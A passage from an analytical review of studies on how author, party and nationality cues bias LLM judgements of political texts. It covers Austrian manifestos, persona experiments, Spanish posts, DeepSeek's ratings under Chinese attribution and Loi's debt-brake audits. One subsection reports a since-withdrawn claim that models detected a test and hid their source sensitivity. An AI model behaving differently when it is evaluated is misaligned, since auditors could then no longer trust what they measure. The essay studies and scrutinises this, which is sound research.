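Some of these changed labels may be correct, because knowing the party can clarify what a vague sentence means. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants," which is probably an offer of help if the Greens say it and a threat of restrictions if the Freedom Party says it.

Probability theory says how much weight the name deserves. If the wording and the party are separate pieces of evidence about the author's position, then

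odds that the statement is positive = odds from the wording alone × k

where k is how many times likelier a positive statement is than a negative one to come from that party. Suppose k is 9 for the Greens, close to the figure in the table. A sentence with an even chance of being positive rises to 90%. One that already had a 95% chance rises to 99.4%, which nobody would notice, and one with a 5% chance rises to 32%. The name matters most when the text says least.

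Similarly, the models were most likely to change their label for statements they had called neutral when no party was named. When the statements were attributed to the Social Democrats, GPT-4o changed 18% of its labels from neutral to positive and none from neutral to negative. Human coders changed similar shares in each direction, which looks more like ordinary disagreement between coders than a response to the party.

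A larger effect in models than in people is therefore not necessarily worse. If pro-immigration sentences in Austrian manifestos are nine times as likely as hostile ones to come from the Greens, the models gave the party name about the right weight and the human coders gave it too little. Each statement came from a real party, so a researcher could check whether giving a model the correct party name brings its labels closer to those of experts who have read the whole manifesto. That test would distinguish good inference from prejudice far better than a comparison with ten coders.

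Some results are harder to defend as interpretation. The two OpenAI models were more likely than people to change a label from positive to neutral when the Freedom Party's name was added, even though they had classified the sentence as positive without it. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders also varied by party. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it was 0.68 for statements under the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for those under the Freedom Party's.

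The researchers then told the models to ignore the party, but it still influenced the labels. For the Greens and the Social Democrats, the shift towards positive labels even grew slightly. A model that still uses the party name after this instruction has failed at the task, even if using it would be sensible without the instruction. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get neutral judgements just by asking for them, though newer models may follow the instruction better.

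The effect also depended on the subject. Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no systematic difference between the parties when they used 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive matters. The models seem to have relied on what they had learned about each party's position on immigration, and there was less to learn about the parties' positions on less divisive subjects.

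These results concern only what a sentence means, because the researchers didn't ask the models whether they agreed with the statements or found them well argued.

### Four opinion studies repeated without personas

Psychologists call reasoning motivated when a goal affects how someone handles information, whether the goal is to be accurate or to reach a conclusion that suits their side. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four American studies of motivated reasoning on ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen, asking the models for opinions. Most of the models were small and cheap, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. In the main experiment, the prompts gave the models no persona, only the text and questions that the human participants had seen.

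Bolsen, Druckman and Cook's 2014 study of an energy law supplied 15 of the conditions. Some people read nothing about parties. Others read that the law had support from their own party, the other party or some members of both, or strong support from both. Some also learned that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which was meant to make them think as partisans. Others learned that they would have to justify their opinion, which was meant to make them careful. Bolsen and Druckman's 2015 study of fracking and carbon nanotubes supplied 12 conditions. It varied whether people read scientific information, claims that politics had tainted the science, or warnings about such claims and corrections to them.

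Another 26 conditions came from the experiment by Druckman and colleagues on drilling and the DREAM Act, in which party conflict overrode the stronger argument. The last 20 came from Mullinix (2016), who asked about a tax cut and an education bill called the Student Success Act. He varied how polarised the parties seemed, whether the proposal would affect the participant personally, and whether the endorsements matched the parties' usual positions, reversed them or were absent. Because some endorsements were reversed, his design is the closest of the four to Cohen's welfare experiment.

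Pate and colleagues scaled the human samples down so that the smallest condition had 44 answers. Each model received 775, 557, 1,292 and 950 requests for the four studies, or 3,574 in all. The ten models together received about 35,700.

To compare a model with people, the researchers used Kendall's tau, a measure of whether two lists rank things in the same order. It takes every pair of conditions and checks whether the model and the human participants agree on which one produced more support. Ignoring ties,

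tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings and 0 means no relationship. Only three models answered often enough to be compared on all four studies.

| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Drilling and DREAM Act | Tax and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
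| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Across all ten models, the researchers could calculate 22 of the 40 possible correlations. Only three were clearly above zero: those for GPT-4o mini and Mistral's 8x7B model (0.42) on the energy law, and one for Qwen2.5 on drilling and the DREAM Act. Pate and colleagues conclude that models without a persona do not reproduce human motivated reasoning. They got much the same result when they asked some of the models to explain their answers, and when they repeated the fracking and nanotubes study with personas that matched the original participants' age, party, income and other traits.

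### Missing answers and ratings of arguments

The other 18 correlations are missing because the researchers excluded a model from a study if it failed to give more than 10% of the answers in any condition. They excluded Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four studies. The missing answers were concentrated in certain conditions. On drilling and the DREAM Act, six models skipped the question mostly in the control condition, which gave them no arguments. On the energy law, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt said it would have to justify a party affiliation.

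Some models declined to answer, saying that an AI has no opinions. But models that reason before answering had more missing answers than the others, and Pate and colleagues had found in early tests that a low limit on output length kept many of these models from giving an answer. They raised the limit, but some of the missing answers may still be responses that it cut off. Whatever the cause, if a party cue affects whether a model answers, averaging the answers will miss that effect.

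For the two studies that included arguments, the researchers also compared each model's opinion of a policy with its ratings of the arguments for and against it. Among people, the two correlated closely, with a tau of 0.79 for drilling and the DREAM Act and 0.90 for tax and education. The models' correlations were lower, ranging from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first study and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second. Asking the models for reasons raised most of these correlations, and GPT-4o mini reached the human level in the first study.

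Pate and colleagues treat the gap as inconsistency, but the human figures are a doubtful standard. Druckman and colleagues found that people are biased towards their own side's arguments, and this bias pushes their opinions and their ratings of arguments closer together. A weaker link between the two in a model may just mean that the model, like Cohen's students, can recognise a good argument for a policy it opposes.

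The ratings give more reason for concern. In the drilling experiment, people had already sorted the arguments into strong and weak ones, but only o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 gave ratings that reliably matched that sorting for drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash did for the DREAM Act. In Mullinix's study, the arguments stayed the same and only the surrounding information changed, yet most models' ratings of the two sides changed noticeably between conditions. Party endorsements, statements about personal importance, or randomness could have caused this, and the reported comparisons do not separate these effects.

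### What a low resemblance to people means

A model can follow party cues even if its responses differ from people's in other ways. In this made-up example, people support a policy more when their party backs it and when the argument for it is strong. The model also responds to the party's backing, but it rates the weak argument above the strong one.

| Condition | People's support | Model's support |
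|---|---|---|
| Party in favour, strong argument | 6 | 4 |
| Party in favour, weak argument | 5 | 6 |
| Party against, strong argument | 4 | 3 |
| Party against, weak argument | 3 | 5 |

The party's support raises the model's score by one point with either argument, so the cue effect is 1. But the model puts three of the six pairs in the same order as people do and three in the opposite order, so tau is 0. Conversely, a model that ignored parties could score well on tau in an experiment where arguments moved people more than parties did.

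The human data are also noisy. Where the original studies split their results by party, the researchers compared the models with Democrats, because most models lean left. With groups as small as those in the drilling experiment, a second sample of real Democrats would probably not match the first perfectly.

Some of the instructions may not work on a model. A person who expects to defend her party affiliation in a few minutes has a reputation to think about, but a model answering one isolated request does not. A model without a persona also has no party of its own, so "your party supports this law" has no obvious meaning. On fracking and nanotubes, the models' answers favored the technology in almost every condition, which left little variation for any cue to explain.

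The results are a good reason not to use these models as stand-ins for survey participants. They provide much less evidence about whether the models follow party cues. To test that, one would calculate each model's cue effect directly from Mullinix's reversed endorsements, without comparing it to the effect in people.

### Models told to take a side

When a prompt does give the model a party, the effects are large. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o that it was a Republican who believed in free markets and fewer government services, or a Democrat who believed in more services. They then asked it to rate its agreement with six statements of Republican values and six of Democratic values on a scale from −3 to +3, repeating each question 100 times.

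| Assigned identity | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 |

When GPT-4o answered as a Republican, it agreed more with its own side's statements (by 2.43 points) and less with the other side's (by 2.97). When it answered as a Democrat, the corresponding shifts were 0.41 and 1.02 points. Dong and colleagues conclude that hostility to the other side is at least as strong as favouritism towards the model's own side.

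The second half of that comparison is largely due to the limits of the scale. Without an assigned identity, GPT-4o's agreement with the Democratic statements was already 2.43, so it could rise by only 0.57. The Democratic identity raised it by 72% of that amount. Agreement with the Republican statements could fall by 1.47, and it fell by 69% of that. With the Republican identity, agreement with Republican statements rose by 54% of the possible amount, and agreement with Democratic statements fell by 55%. As shares of the possible change, in-group and out-group effects are almost the same size.

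"Hostility" may also be the wrong word, because the two sets of statements differ in content, so the experiment cannot separate dislike of a group from disagreement with its views. For example, one of the Democratic statements is that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime. A model playing a Republican could reject this because it expects Republicans to reject the idea, whoever proposes it. The prompt also described the assigned party's beliefs. When it included only the party name or only the description, the pattern was the same but much smaller.

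An assigned identity can affect how a model judges evidence as well as its values. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Dash and colleagues found that models with political personas judged evidence by how well it fitted their assigned identity. Pate and colleagues contrast this with their own results and suggest that any motives models display depend heavily on the persona. But Dash and colleagues did not vary who presented the evidence, so they tested only the fit between a claim and the model's assigned identity. A group cue attached to the claim might work differently.

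### Spanish posts under three politicians' names

The largest experiment to combine personas with varied author names appeared shortly before Spain's general election of 29 November 2026. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) collected 1,075 X posts by Pedro Sánchez of the centre-left PSOE, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right PP and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right VOX. The posts were about the economy, household costs, immigration or corruption. The researchers replaced the names of the three leaders and their parties with placeholders and showed each post in four versions, one unsigned and one under each leader's name.

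The readers were 791 personas, all played by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each persona had a short biography and a set of scores for cultural or moral values, but no party. In a separate request, the model placed each persona on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), but the prompts for judging posts did not include this number. Each post went to 300 personas, who could support it (+1), stay neutral (0) or reject it (−1). Removing a few incomplete sets left 322,470 comparisons, each covering one persona's reactions to the four versions of one post.

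Unsigned posts had an average score of 0.24. Naming Abascal lowered it by 0.19. Naming Sánchez or Feijóo lowered it by 0.10 in each case, but the equal drops came from opposite reactions. Between 65% and 70% of individual answers stayed the same, depending on the name.

| Personas | Sánchez named | Feijóo named | Abascal named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (1–4) | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
| Centre (5–6) | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
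| Right (7–10) | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

Left-leaning personas penalised Sánchez least and right-leaning ones penalised him most. Outside the topic of corruption, naming the leader closest to a persona's politics usually didn't lower its support. It clearly raised support only once, when Sánchez's name increased left-leaning personas' support for posts on the economy by 0.04. Yeste and colleagues note that this resembles Nicholson's experiment on people, in which Obama's and McCain's names lowered support on the other side without raising it on their own.

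On corruption, by contrast, every group penalised every leader, and left-leaning personas marked down Sánchez (−0.338) about as heavily as Feijóo (−0.329). Unsigned posts on corruption scored close to zero, but when a post carried any of the three leaders' names, more than half of the responses were rejections. The researchers suggest that the model may treat a signed statement as a partisan act, and a rival politician's accusation of corruption is an obvious example.

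Another possible reason is that many of these posts make no sense under a different name. A post that attacks Sánchez's government for corruption would be absurd under his own name. A keyword search by Yeste and colleagues flagged 207 of the 268 corruption posts (77%) as implausible under at least one of the names, compared with 36% of posts on other topics. Across all topics, the penalty was smallest when the name was the real author's and largest when it was implausible. This pattern resembles Claude's low score for Esken's supposed defence of the debt brake more than Cohen's result with unexpected backers. Mismatch is unlikely to explain everything, because Feijóo wrote 127 of the corruption posts and even right-leaning personas marked the topic down by 0.235 under his name.

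The prompt probably enlarged the effects. It instructed the model to use the displayed name "as part of the experimental context" and not to question whether the attribution was real. Each request also contained ten posts under the same name, which made the name hard to overlook. A model that ignored the name would have been disobeying its instructions, the opposite of the situation in the Austrian experiment.

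The content of the posts made a bigger difference than any name. When unsigned, Sánchez's posts averaged 0.47, Feijóo's 0.28 and Abascal's −0.35, a spread of 0.82. Topic accounts for part of this spread, since 54% of Abascal's posts were about corruption, compared with only 5% of Sánchez's. The model may also have guessed the author from the views expressed, in which case some of the apparent content effect is a cue effect. As with Bullock's and Cohen's policies, the ratio of 0.82 to 0.19 applies only to these texts.

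### Comparison with 48 opinion surveys

Spain's Centre for Sociological Research regularly asks people to rate party leaders from 1 to 10 and to place themselves on the same left–right scale. Yeste and colleagues used 48 of these surveys, from April 2022 to October 2026, with 175,764 usable respondents. They compared each group's ranking of the leaders with the matching personas' ranking, which was based on the size of the penalties.

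Over the whole period, the personas ranked the leaders in the same order as the survey respondents did. People on the left put Sánchez first, then Feijóo, then Abascal. People in the centre put Feijóo first, then Sánchez, then Abascal, and people on the right put Feijóo first, then Abascal, then Sánchez. In the 48 individual surveys, the personas' order matched the respondents' in all 48 for the left, 39 for the centre and 32 for the right.

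Three leaders can be ranked in only six ways, and anyone who follows Spanish politics could guess most of the rankings. The agreement in the centre is weak, because the centrist personas' penalties for Sánchez and Feijóo differed by 0.002, while real centrists rated Feijóo more than a point higher. The penalties also differ in kind from the survey ratings, because they measure how much a leader's name harms a post rather than how much someone likes him.

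Right-wing respondents put the leaders in the same order as the personas did in every survey up to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 after that, as Abascal caught up with Feijóo and often overtook him. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024. Yeste and colleagues rightly say that the timing doesn't prove that the cutoff caused the change, but it is what one would expect if the personas were repeating what had been written about Spanish voters before the cutoff.

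### Playing a partisan and judging without a role

If that explanation is correct, the penalties are predictions. When asked to react as a retired nurse with strong views on equality, the model estimates how such a person would respond to Abascal. To do this well, it needs to know about Spanish politics but doesn't need an opinion about it. Accurate role-play would therefore produce all the penalties in the table, even if the model judged signed and unsigned arguments the same way when it had no assigned role.

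Playing a role may not completely hide the model's own leanings. GPT-4o agreed with Democratic statements at 2.84 when it played a Democrat, but with Republican statements at only 0.90 when it played a Republican. Its left-leaning default could have lowered the second figure. But the Republican list included the claim that no one can feel naturally homosexual, which many real Republicans would reject, so the lower figure may accurately reflect Republican views. Abascal's name had a more negative effect than Feijóo's in every group of personas, which also has two possible explanations: the model's own response to him, or its having learned that most Spaniards rated him lower.

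One can think of a name's effect on a model playing a persona as the sum of two parts, the reaction the model predicts for the character and the reaction it would have without the persona. Varying the persona changes only the first part, so it can't reveal the second. To measure the second, Yeste and colleagues would need to show the same posts under the same names to a model without a persona and ask for its own assessment. Names do have an effect in experiments without personas. Germani and Spitale, of the University of Zurich, found that when models agree about an unsigned statement, their assessments agree less once it has a named source.

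## Ratings of the same text under different authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested how models that have been given no role to play respond to an author's identity. They asked four models how far they agreed with short political texts, changing only the description of each text's author. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek Reasoner from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All four date from the winter of 2024–25, and newer models have long since replaced them.

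The models also wrote the texts. Each wrote 50 paragraphs on each of 24 topics, from nutrition policy and mask-wearing to Taiwan's sovereignty and the war in Gaza, about the position it judged right. All four models then rated all 4,800 paragraphs from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. In the blind condition, the prompt named no author. The other nine attributed the paragraph to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name and country.

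In the blind condition, where no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a writing model and a rating model, and mostly around 95%. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence against the idea, common in press coverage, that each model carries the ideology of its maker or its maker's country. The main exception was Taiwan, a topic on which DeepSeek agreed 92% with its own paragraphs but only 56% with Grok 2's.

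Such high scores leave little room for an increase, so any bonus for a trusted author would hardly show.

### Where a Chinese author lowered agreement

Agreement fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the paragraphs to "a person from China". DeepSeek's fell the most, by 6.2 percentage points from the blind condition across all 24 topics. Some drops were much larger on the three international politics topics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza).

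| Model giving the rating | Change in agreement on international politics, Chinese author against blind |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 points |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

Mistral's drop was larger than o3-mini's, but only o3-mini's was statistically significant. This can happen because the test uses only the ranking of the scores, not the distances between them. A few of Mistral's scores may have fallen sharply while most hardly changed.

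The change in DeepSeek's agreement also varied widely by topic. Its agreement fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.2 on Gaza. Since every topic had the same number of paragraphs, these figures imply a drop of about 51 points on Taiwan. Taiwan and Ukraine would then account for half of DeepSeek's total drop across 24 topics. On the 21 topics outside international politics, agreement fell by an average of about 3.6 points, but the drop was again uneven. For example, Germani and Spitale found a strong effect on media freedom but none on the regulation of social media or any of the three environmental topics.

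On healthcare, the pattern reversed, and texts attributed to American authors received lower scores, especially from Grok 2. On Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral also scored texts attributed to American authors slightly lower, by 1.5 and 1.8 points.

The most dramatic cases are single paragraphs, which Germani and Spitale picked out as illustrations.

| What the paragraph supports | Model | "A person" | With a nationality |
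|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's independence | DeepSeek | 85% | 0% (China) |
| Ukraine against Russia | DeepSeek | 95% | 15% (China) |
| Free and independent media | DeepSeek | 95% | 20% (China) |
| Universal public healthcare | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (USA) |

The higher scores come from the condition that attributed the text to "a person". Loi describes the 85% for the Taiwan paragraph as the score without attribution, but the prompt did mention an author, without giving a nationality. This makes little difference here, because attributing the text to "a person" changed average scores by less than a point.

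DeepSeek's explanation for rating the Taiwan paragraph 85% was that the argument was coherent but passed over the complexities of the One-China policy. The reason given for the 0% rating was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold that Taiwan is part of China.

### Bias against a nationality or an expected opinion

Germani and Spitale call the overall pattern an anti-Chinese bias. Loi argues that their clearest examples point to a narrower effect, in which the model scores a text lower because its position doesn't match the views the model associates with Chinese speakers. The same idea, source-position fit, might also explain Esken's low score for defending the debt brake.

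Germani and Spitale do not attribute the drop to hostility either, so the two sides are closer than the label suggests. They propose that the models assume people share their government's position, and then judge the text from that point of view.

The results by topic favour the explanation that models rate a text lower when its opinion is not what they expect from someone of the author's nationality. The drop in ratings for Chinese authors was strong on media freedom and absent on climate policy, though general distrust of Chinese people should have affected both. Such distrust also would not explain why Grok 2 gave a zero to an American who wanted public healthcare. Grok 2 wrote that the proposal did not match the American system. The small rise on Gaza would also fit, if the models' texts about the war were closer to Beijing's position than to Washington's.

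Some of the evidence is harder to explain this way. Agreement with Chinese authors also fell on the topic group covering nutrition policy, the World Health Organization and health data, and it is not obvious which opinions about nutrition a model would associate with a Chinese person. Models may therefore apply a small general penalty as well as a large one for unexpected opinions.

Germani and Spitale varied the author but did not pair opposing positions, so their experiment cannot cleanly separate bias against Chinese authors from a response to the fit between author and opinion. Defences of Beijing's claim to Taiwan would settle the question. When a Chinese person signs one, DeepSeek should mark it down if it is biased against Chinese authors, but not if it responds only to the fit. The collection probably contains few such defences, because every paragraph came from a model that had been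 asked for the right position.

The same texts could help to separate the two versions of the expected-opinion account. On Loi's version, a mismatch lowers the text's score, so a defence of Beijing's claim would merely avoid that penalty under a Chinese name. On Germani and Spitale's version, the model answers partly as the author would, so its agreement with such a text should rise well above the blind score, because the supposed author agrees completely.

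Another example fits Germani and Spitale's account. Grok 2 wrote two very similar paragraphs in favour of Taiwan's independence. DeepSeek's rating was 50% when no author was named, but 0% when the prompt said that DeepSeek, "a LLM from China", had written the text. Its stated reason was that the position contradicted the One-China policy. No Chinese person was involved, so distrust of Chinese people cannot explain the lower rating. A model that adopts the official view of whatever country the prompt mentions would behave this way.

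The result can still do harm, because it penalizes people who dissent from the view that the model assigns to their country. Many people disagree with their governments, and a Chinese writer who supports Taiwan's independence would receive a zero for a paragraph that scores 85% when attributed to an unspecified person.

Germani and Spitale also asked the models to rate their agreement with the text, not the strength of its argument. The drops in agreement therefore do not show that the models would have rated the reasoning lower, although some explanations for high scores did include praise for the reasoning.

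### Names of models, news outlets and politicians

Attributing a text to a machine had far less effect than attributing it to a Chinese person. In Germani and Spitale's data, naming "an LLM" as the author lowered agreement by 0.9 points in Mistral, 0.5 in DeepSeek and 0.3 in Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 in o3-mini, compared with naming no author. Naming a human author without giving a nationality had similarly small effects.

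The models did not consistently favour their own work either. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral rated its agreement at 98.3% for paragraphs presented as its own and about 95% for those presented as other models' work. Over all topics, though, every model except o3-mini agreed slightly less with texts under its own name than with unsigned ones. Satla and Nagaraj found a small bonus for a model's own answers, but in ratings of reliability, which had more room to rise than agreement that starts at 95%.

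*Label Over Logic* (2026) concludes that source labels bias people's judgements of fallacies more than those of language models. Among the 415 participants who correctly recalled the source label, comments with faulty reasoning received an average rating of 3.90 with a human label, 3.14 with an AI label and 3.02 in the control group. The difference between the AI label and the control group was small enough to be due to chance, so the gap between the two labels seems to come from the human label raising ratings rather than the AI label lowering them.

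In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues studied which articles models cite when they answer politically sensitive questions. Using news articles from 2024 labeled left-leaning or right-leaning, they found that models consistently tended to cite left-leaning sources. They attribute this more to the outlet than to what the article says.

When a model chooses an article to cite, the options differ in many ways, and there is good reason to consider the outlet. Readers cannot check most reporting, so a newspaper's record of accuracy is evidence about whether its story is true. That record is much weaker evidence about whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. A preference for citing left-leaning outlets could reflect their politics or their perceived reliability, and it would not show that a model rates an argument higher when a left-leaning paper prints it.

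In sentiment classification, the name usually belongs to the person under discussion. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), models classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative towards a named target. One sentence credits Merkel with holding back populist powers in Europe, and its correct label is positive. If a model changed its answer when another politician's name replaced hers, it would be reacting to the name, since the rest of the sentence would be the same.

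The task measures what a model associates with a politician, which may influence how it treats that politician's arguments, but it doesn't involve judging an argument. Comparisons between political groups are also harder to interpret. According to the study, Russian names were overrepresented in one group and women in another, so an apparent reaction to a politician's views may partly be a reaction to nationality or sex.

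### Loi's 26 conversations with two models

Loi asked models how strong arguments were, naming parties, politicians and think tanks as the sources. His first evidence came from an exploratory audit of 26 runs between December 2025 and January 2026, including the debt-brake conversation. Twenty-one runs used German sources and five used Swiss ones. He used Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one model questions another and a judge model scores the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4 asked the questions and scored the transcript in every run. It also answered the questions in 15 runs, and GPT-4o answered them in the other 11.

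In a normal run, the model rated the same argument seven times. The argument was presented first with no author named, then as the work of "policy researchers", and then under the names of politicians and institutions on both sides of the debate, usually ending with a neutral or official body. In nearly every run the model could see its earlier answers, which may have influenced the later ones.

Three runs suggest how much this could matter. In each run, Claude Sonnet 4 received the same argument, attributed to the same names, that comprehensive regulation of AI mainly benefits large technology companies. In one run, the auditing model deleted the earlier answers before each new request.

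| Named source | Earlier answers deleted | Earlier answers visible, first run | Earlier answers visible, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| FDP general secretary | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| SPD digital policy spokesperson | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Hans Böckler Foundation (trade unions) | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Bertelsmann Foundation | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The scores were almost identical when the earlier answers were deleted, and differed by up to 0.30 when they were visible. A model that has just rated an argument under a business-friendly name may compare sources when it answers the next request. But each request in the run with deletions contained both the unsigned and the signed text, so the model may have given similar scores because it saw the same words twice. This single run is therefore only a reason for caution about the other 24 runs with seven ratings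 and no deletions.

The largest difference was 0.43. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an argument about AI as a national security threat 0.78 when it was attributed to Germany's federal cybersecurity office, and 0.35 when it was attributed to the Chaos Computer Club, a hacker association that campaigns on digital rights. In a Swiss run with the same argument, the scores were 0.75 for the national cybersecurity centre and 0.35 for a digital rights group. The sources in each pair differ in official authority as well as expected position, so the model might have deferred to the government body regardless of that body's expected position.

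GPT-4o was much steadier, with no difference above 0.12 in any run.

### Two politicians on both sides of the debt brake

Loi also ran audits on an argument for reforming the debt brake, so Lindner and Esken were each named as the author of arguments on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4's score for the reform argument rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Lindner, who had defended the rule as finance minister. The model's explanation was that the economic pressure must be severe if even he now wanted reform. In the run with the opposing argument, Esken's score had fallen because the position was unexpected for her.

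Together, the four scores cast doubt on both explanations. If each politician gets credit for arguing what people expect, Lindner should lead Esken by more when the text defends the debt brake.

| Model and politician | Keep the debt brake | Reform the debt brake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Lindner | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Esken | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Lindner's lead | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| GPT-4o, Lindner | 0.78 | 0.82 |
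| GPT-4o, Esken | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Lindner's lead | +0.04 | −0.02 |

Claude Sonnet 4 rated both texts higher when they were attributed to the former finance minister than when they were attributed to Esken. The gap was larger for the reform argument, which is the opposite of what source-position fit predicts. The prompts introduced him as "Former Finance Minister" and her as co-chair of her party, so his scores may have been higher because his title suggests knowledge of public finances. GPT-4o's scores follow the predicted pattern, but the differences are tiny. With one conversation per model and text, neither result is strong evidence. They do show why a single low score with a plausible explanation, such as Esken's 0.60, is poor evidence for fit.

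### The claim that models hide the effect when they detect a test

In eight of the 26 runs, five with Claude Sonnet 4 and three with GPT-4o, the model gave the same score all seven times. Loi's January 2026 version attributed this to the models noticing the test and suppressing their sensitivity to sources. If so, an audit could miss the effect it was meant to detect.

Loi withdrew the claim in October 2026 after rechecking the raw records. The January account relied on the wording of the requests. In all eight runs, the auditing model had made clear that it was working through a series, by mentioning another argument to evaluate or a comparison to continue. But it had done the same in ten runs where the scores varied. Two of the Swiss runs with identical scores also ended with Claude Sonnet 4 saying that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it, but this came after the ratings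 and does not show what produced them. In another Swiss run, where the scores differed by 0.40, the same model ended by stressing the importance of considering the source.

The wording may still have had some influence. By Loi's counts, seven runs lacked the serial wording, and the scores varied in all seven. Even if this pattern is not due to chance, it does not show that the models detected a test. A model told that more versions are coming might recognise the text and repeat its first score to be consistent. Finding out whether detection plays a part would require changing only the wording, which Loi did not do.

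Loi withdrew several other claims at the same time. The January version named the wrong Claude model and said each rating began with a fresh context, when almost none did. It also reported that the models penalised one political side three times as often as the other, and that some models were 6 to 15 times as sensitive as others. Loi now says ratings from a single running conversation cannot support either figure. Earlier checks missed several of these errors because an AI assistant compared the paper with a summary of the data instead of the data itself. The October version lists every rating, so readers can make comparisons like the ones above.

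### Six arguments under paired names

Loi then tested the idea of source-position fit in *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026), a preregistered study (he published the design before collecting the data). He used six fixed texts, two taking opposite positions on each of three subjects: AI policy in the United States, Germany's debt brake and nuclear energy in Switzerland. He attributed both texts on a subject to each of two organisations. With one deliberate exception, he chose pairs of organisations that people would expect to disagree.

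Each rating came from a separate request, so no model could see its other scores, which removed the audit's most serious flaw. The study collected 2,976 usable ratings from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Jev, an evaluation system that scores texts by its own criteria. Not every system rated every subject.

Loi leads with a result from GPT-6 Sol. The two texts argued about AI, one from a national security standpoint and the other from a civil rights standpoint. The named sources were CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and College Republicans, a student group.

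| | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.281 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |
| Content effect | −0.383 | −0.082 | |

Loi calculated the cue effects from unrounded averages, so subtracting the scores shown can give a slightly different last digit. The interaction is about −0.301.

A general dislike of CODEPINK does not explain an interaction this large. If the model had rated everything under that name 0.28 lower, the civil-rights argument would have scored about 0.44 instead of 0.742. The limits of the scale do not explain it either, since all four scores are well away from 0 and 1.

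The civil-rights text scored higher than the other text under both organisations' names, by 0.38 under CODEPINK and by only 0.08 under College Republicans. Scores were 0.13 lower on average under CODEPINK, but the name affected the two texts so differently that this average describes neither well.

Source-position fit explains the first row well. People would not expect an anti-war group to make a national-security case, and in one of the evaluations that Loi read, the model even questioned whether CODEPINK had made it, though a model's written reasons may not reveal what caused its score. Fit explains the second row less well. If an unexpected source lowers a score, a civil-rights argument should score lower under College Republicans than under CODEPINK, but the scores were almost the same. Almost the whole interaction comes from one combination of text and name. GPT-6 Sol may not treat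 concern for civil rights as unusual among Republican students, or it may penalise only the most implausible pairings. In the Spanish posts, the largest penalties also occurred under implausible names.

Expertise is a less plausible alternative explanation here than in Lindner's case, because a student group has no obvious authority on national security. But the two organisations also differ in fame and reputation. A test could remove these differences by using two invented organisations, each described in one sentence, with the descriptions differing only in whether the organisation usually opposes military spending. If the penalty remained, the position expected of the organisation would be the most likely cause.

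### Systems with small interactions and the AfD comparison

Loi treated an interaction of more than 0.05 in either direction as large enough to note. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each exceeded this threshold on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the argument for keeping the debt brake lower when it was attributed to Grüne Jugend, the youth wing of the Greens, than when it was attributed to Junge Liberale, the youth organisation of the FDP. GPT-4o and Jev stayed below the threshold on every pair they rated.

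How impressive 0.05 is depends on how much the ratings scatter. The 2,976 ratings fall into 154 combinations of system, text and source, or about 19 each. With n = 19 and an invented standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of an interaction is

2 × 0.10 / √19 ≈ 0.046

so differences of 0.05 would often arise by chance, and among 41 comparisons there would be several. If the standard deviation were 0.03, the standard error would be 0.014 and the same difference would be hard to dismiss. GPT-6 Sol's interaction of −0.301 is far beyond chance in either case.

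For the same reason, Loi points out, the small values for GPT-4o and Jev do not show that these systems ignore the source. GPT-4o was also the steadier model in his audit, so two sets of data suggest that it reacts less to the source than the Claude models do when it rates the strength of an argument. This may not hold for other tasks. GPT-4o changed many of its labels for Austrian statements on immigration when a party's name appeared, though those statements were often vaguer than a complete argument.

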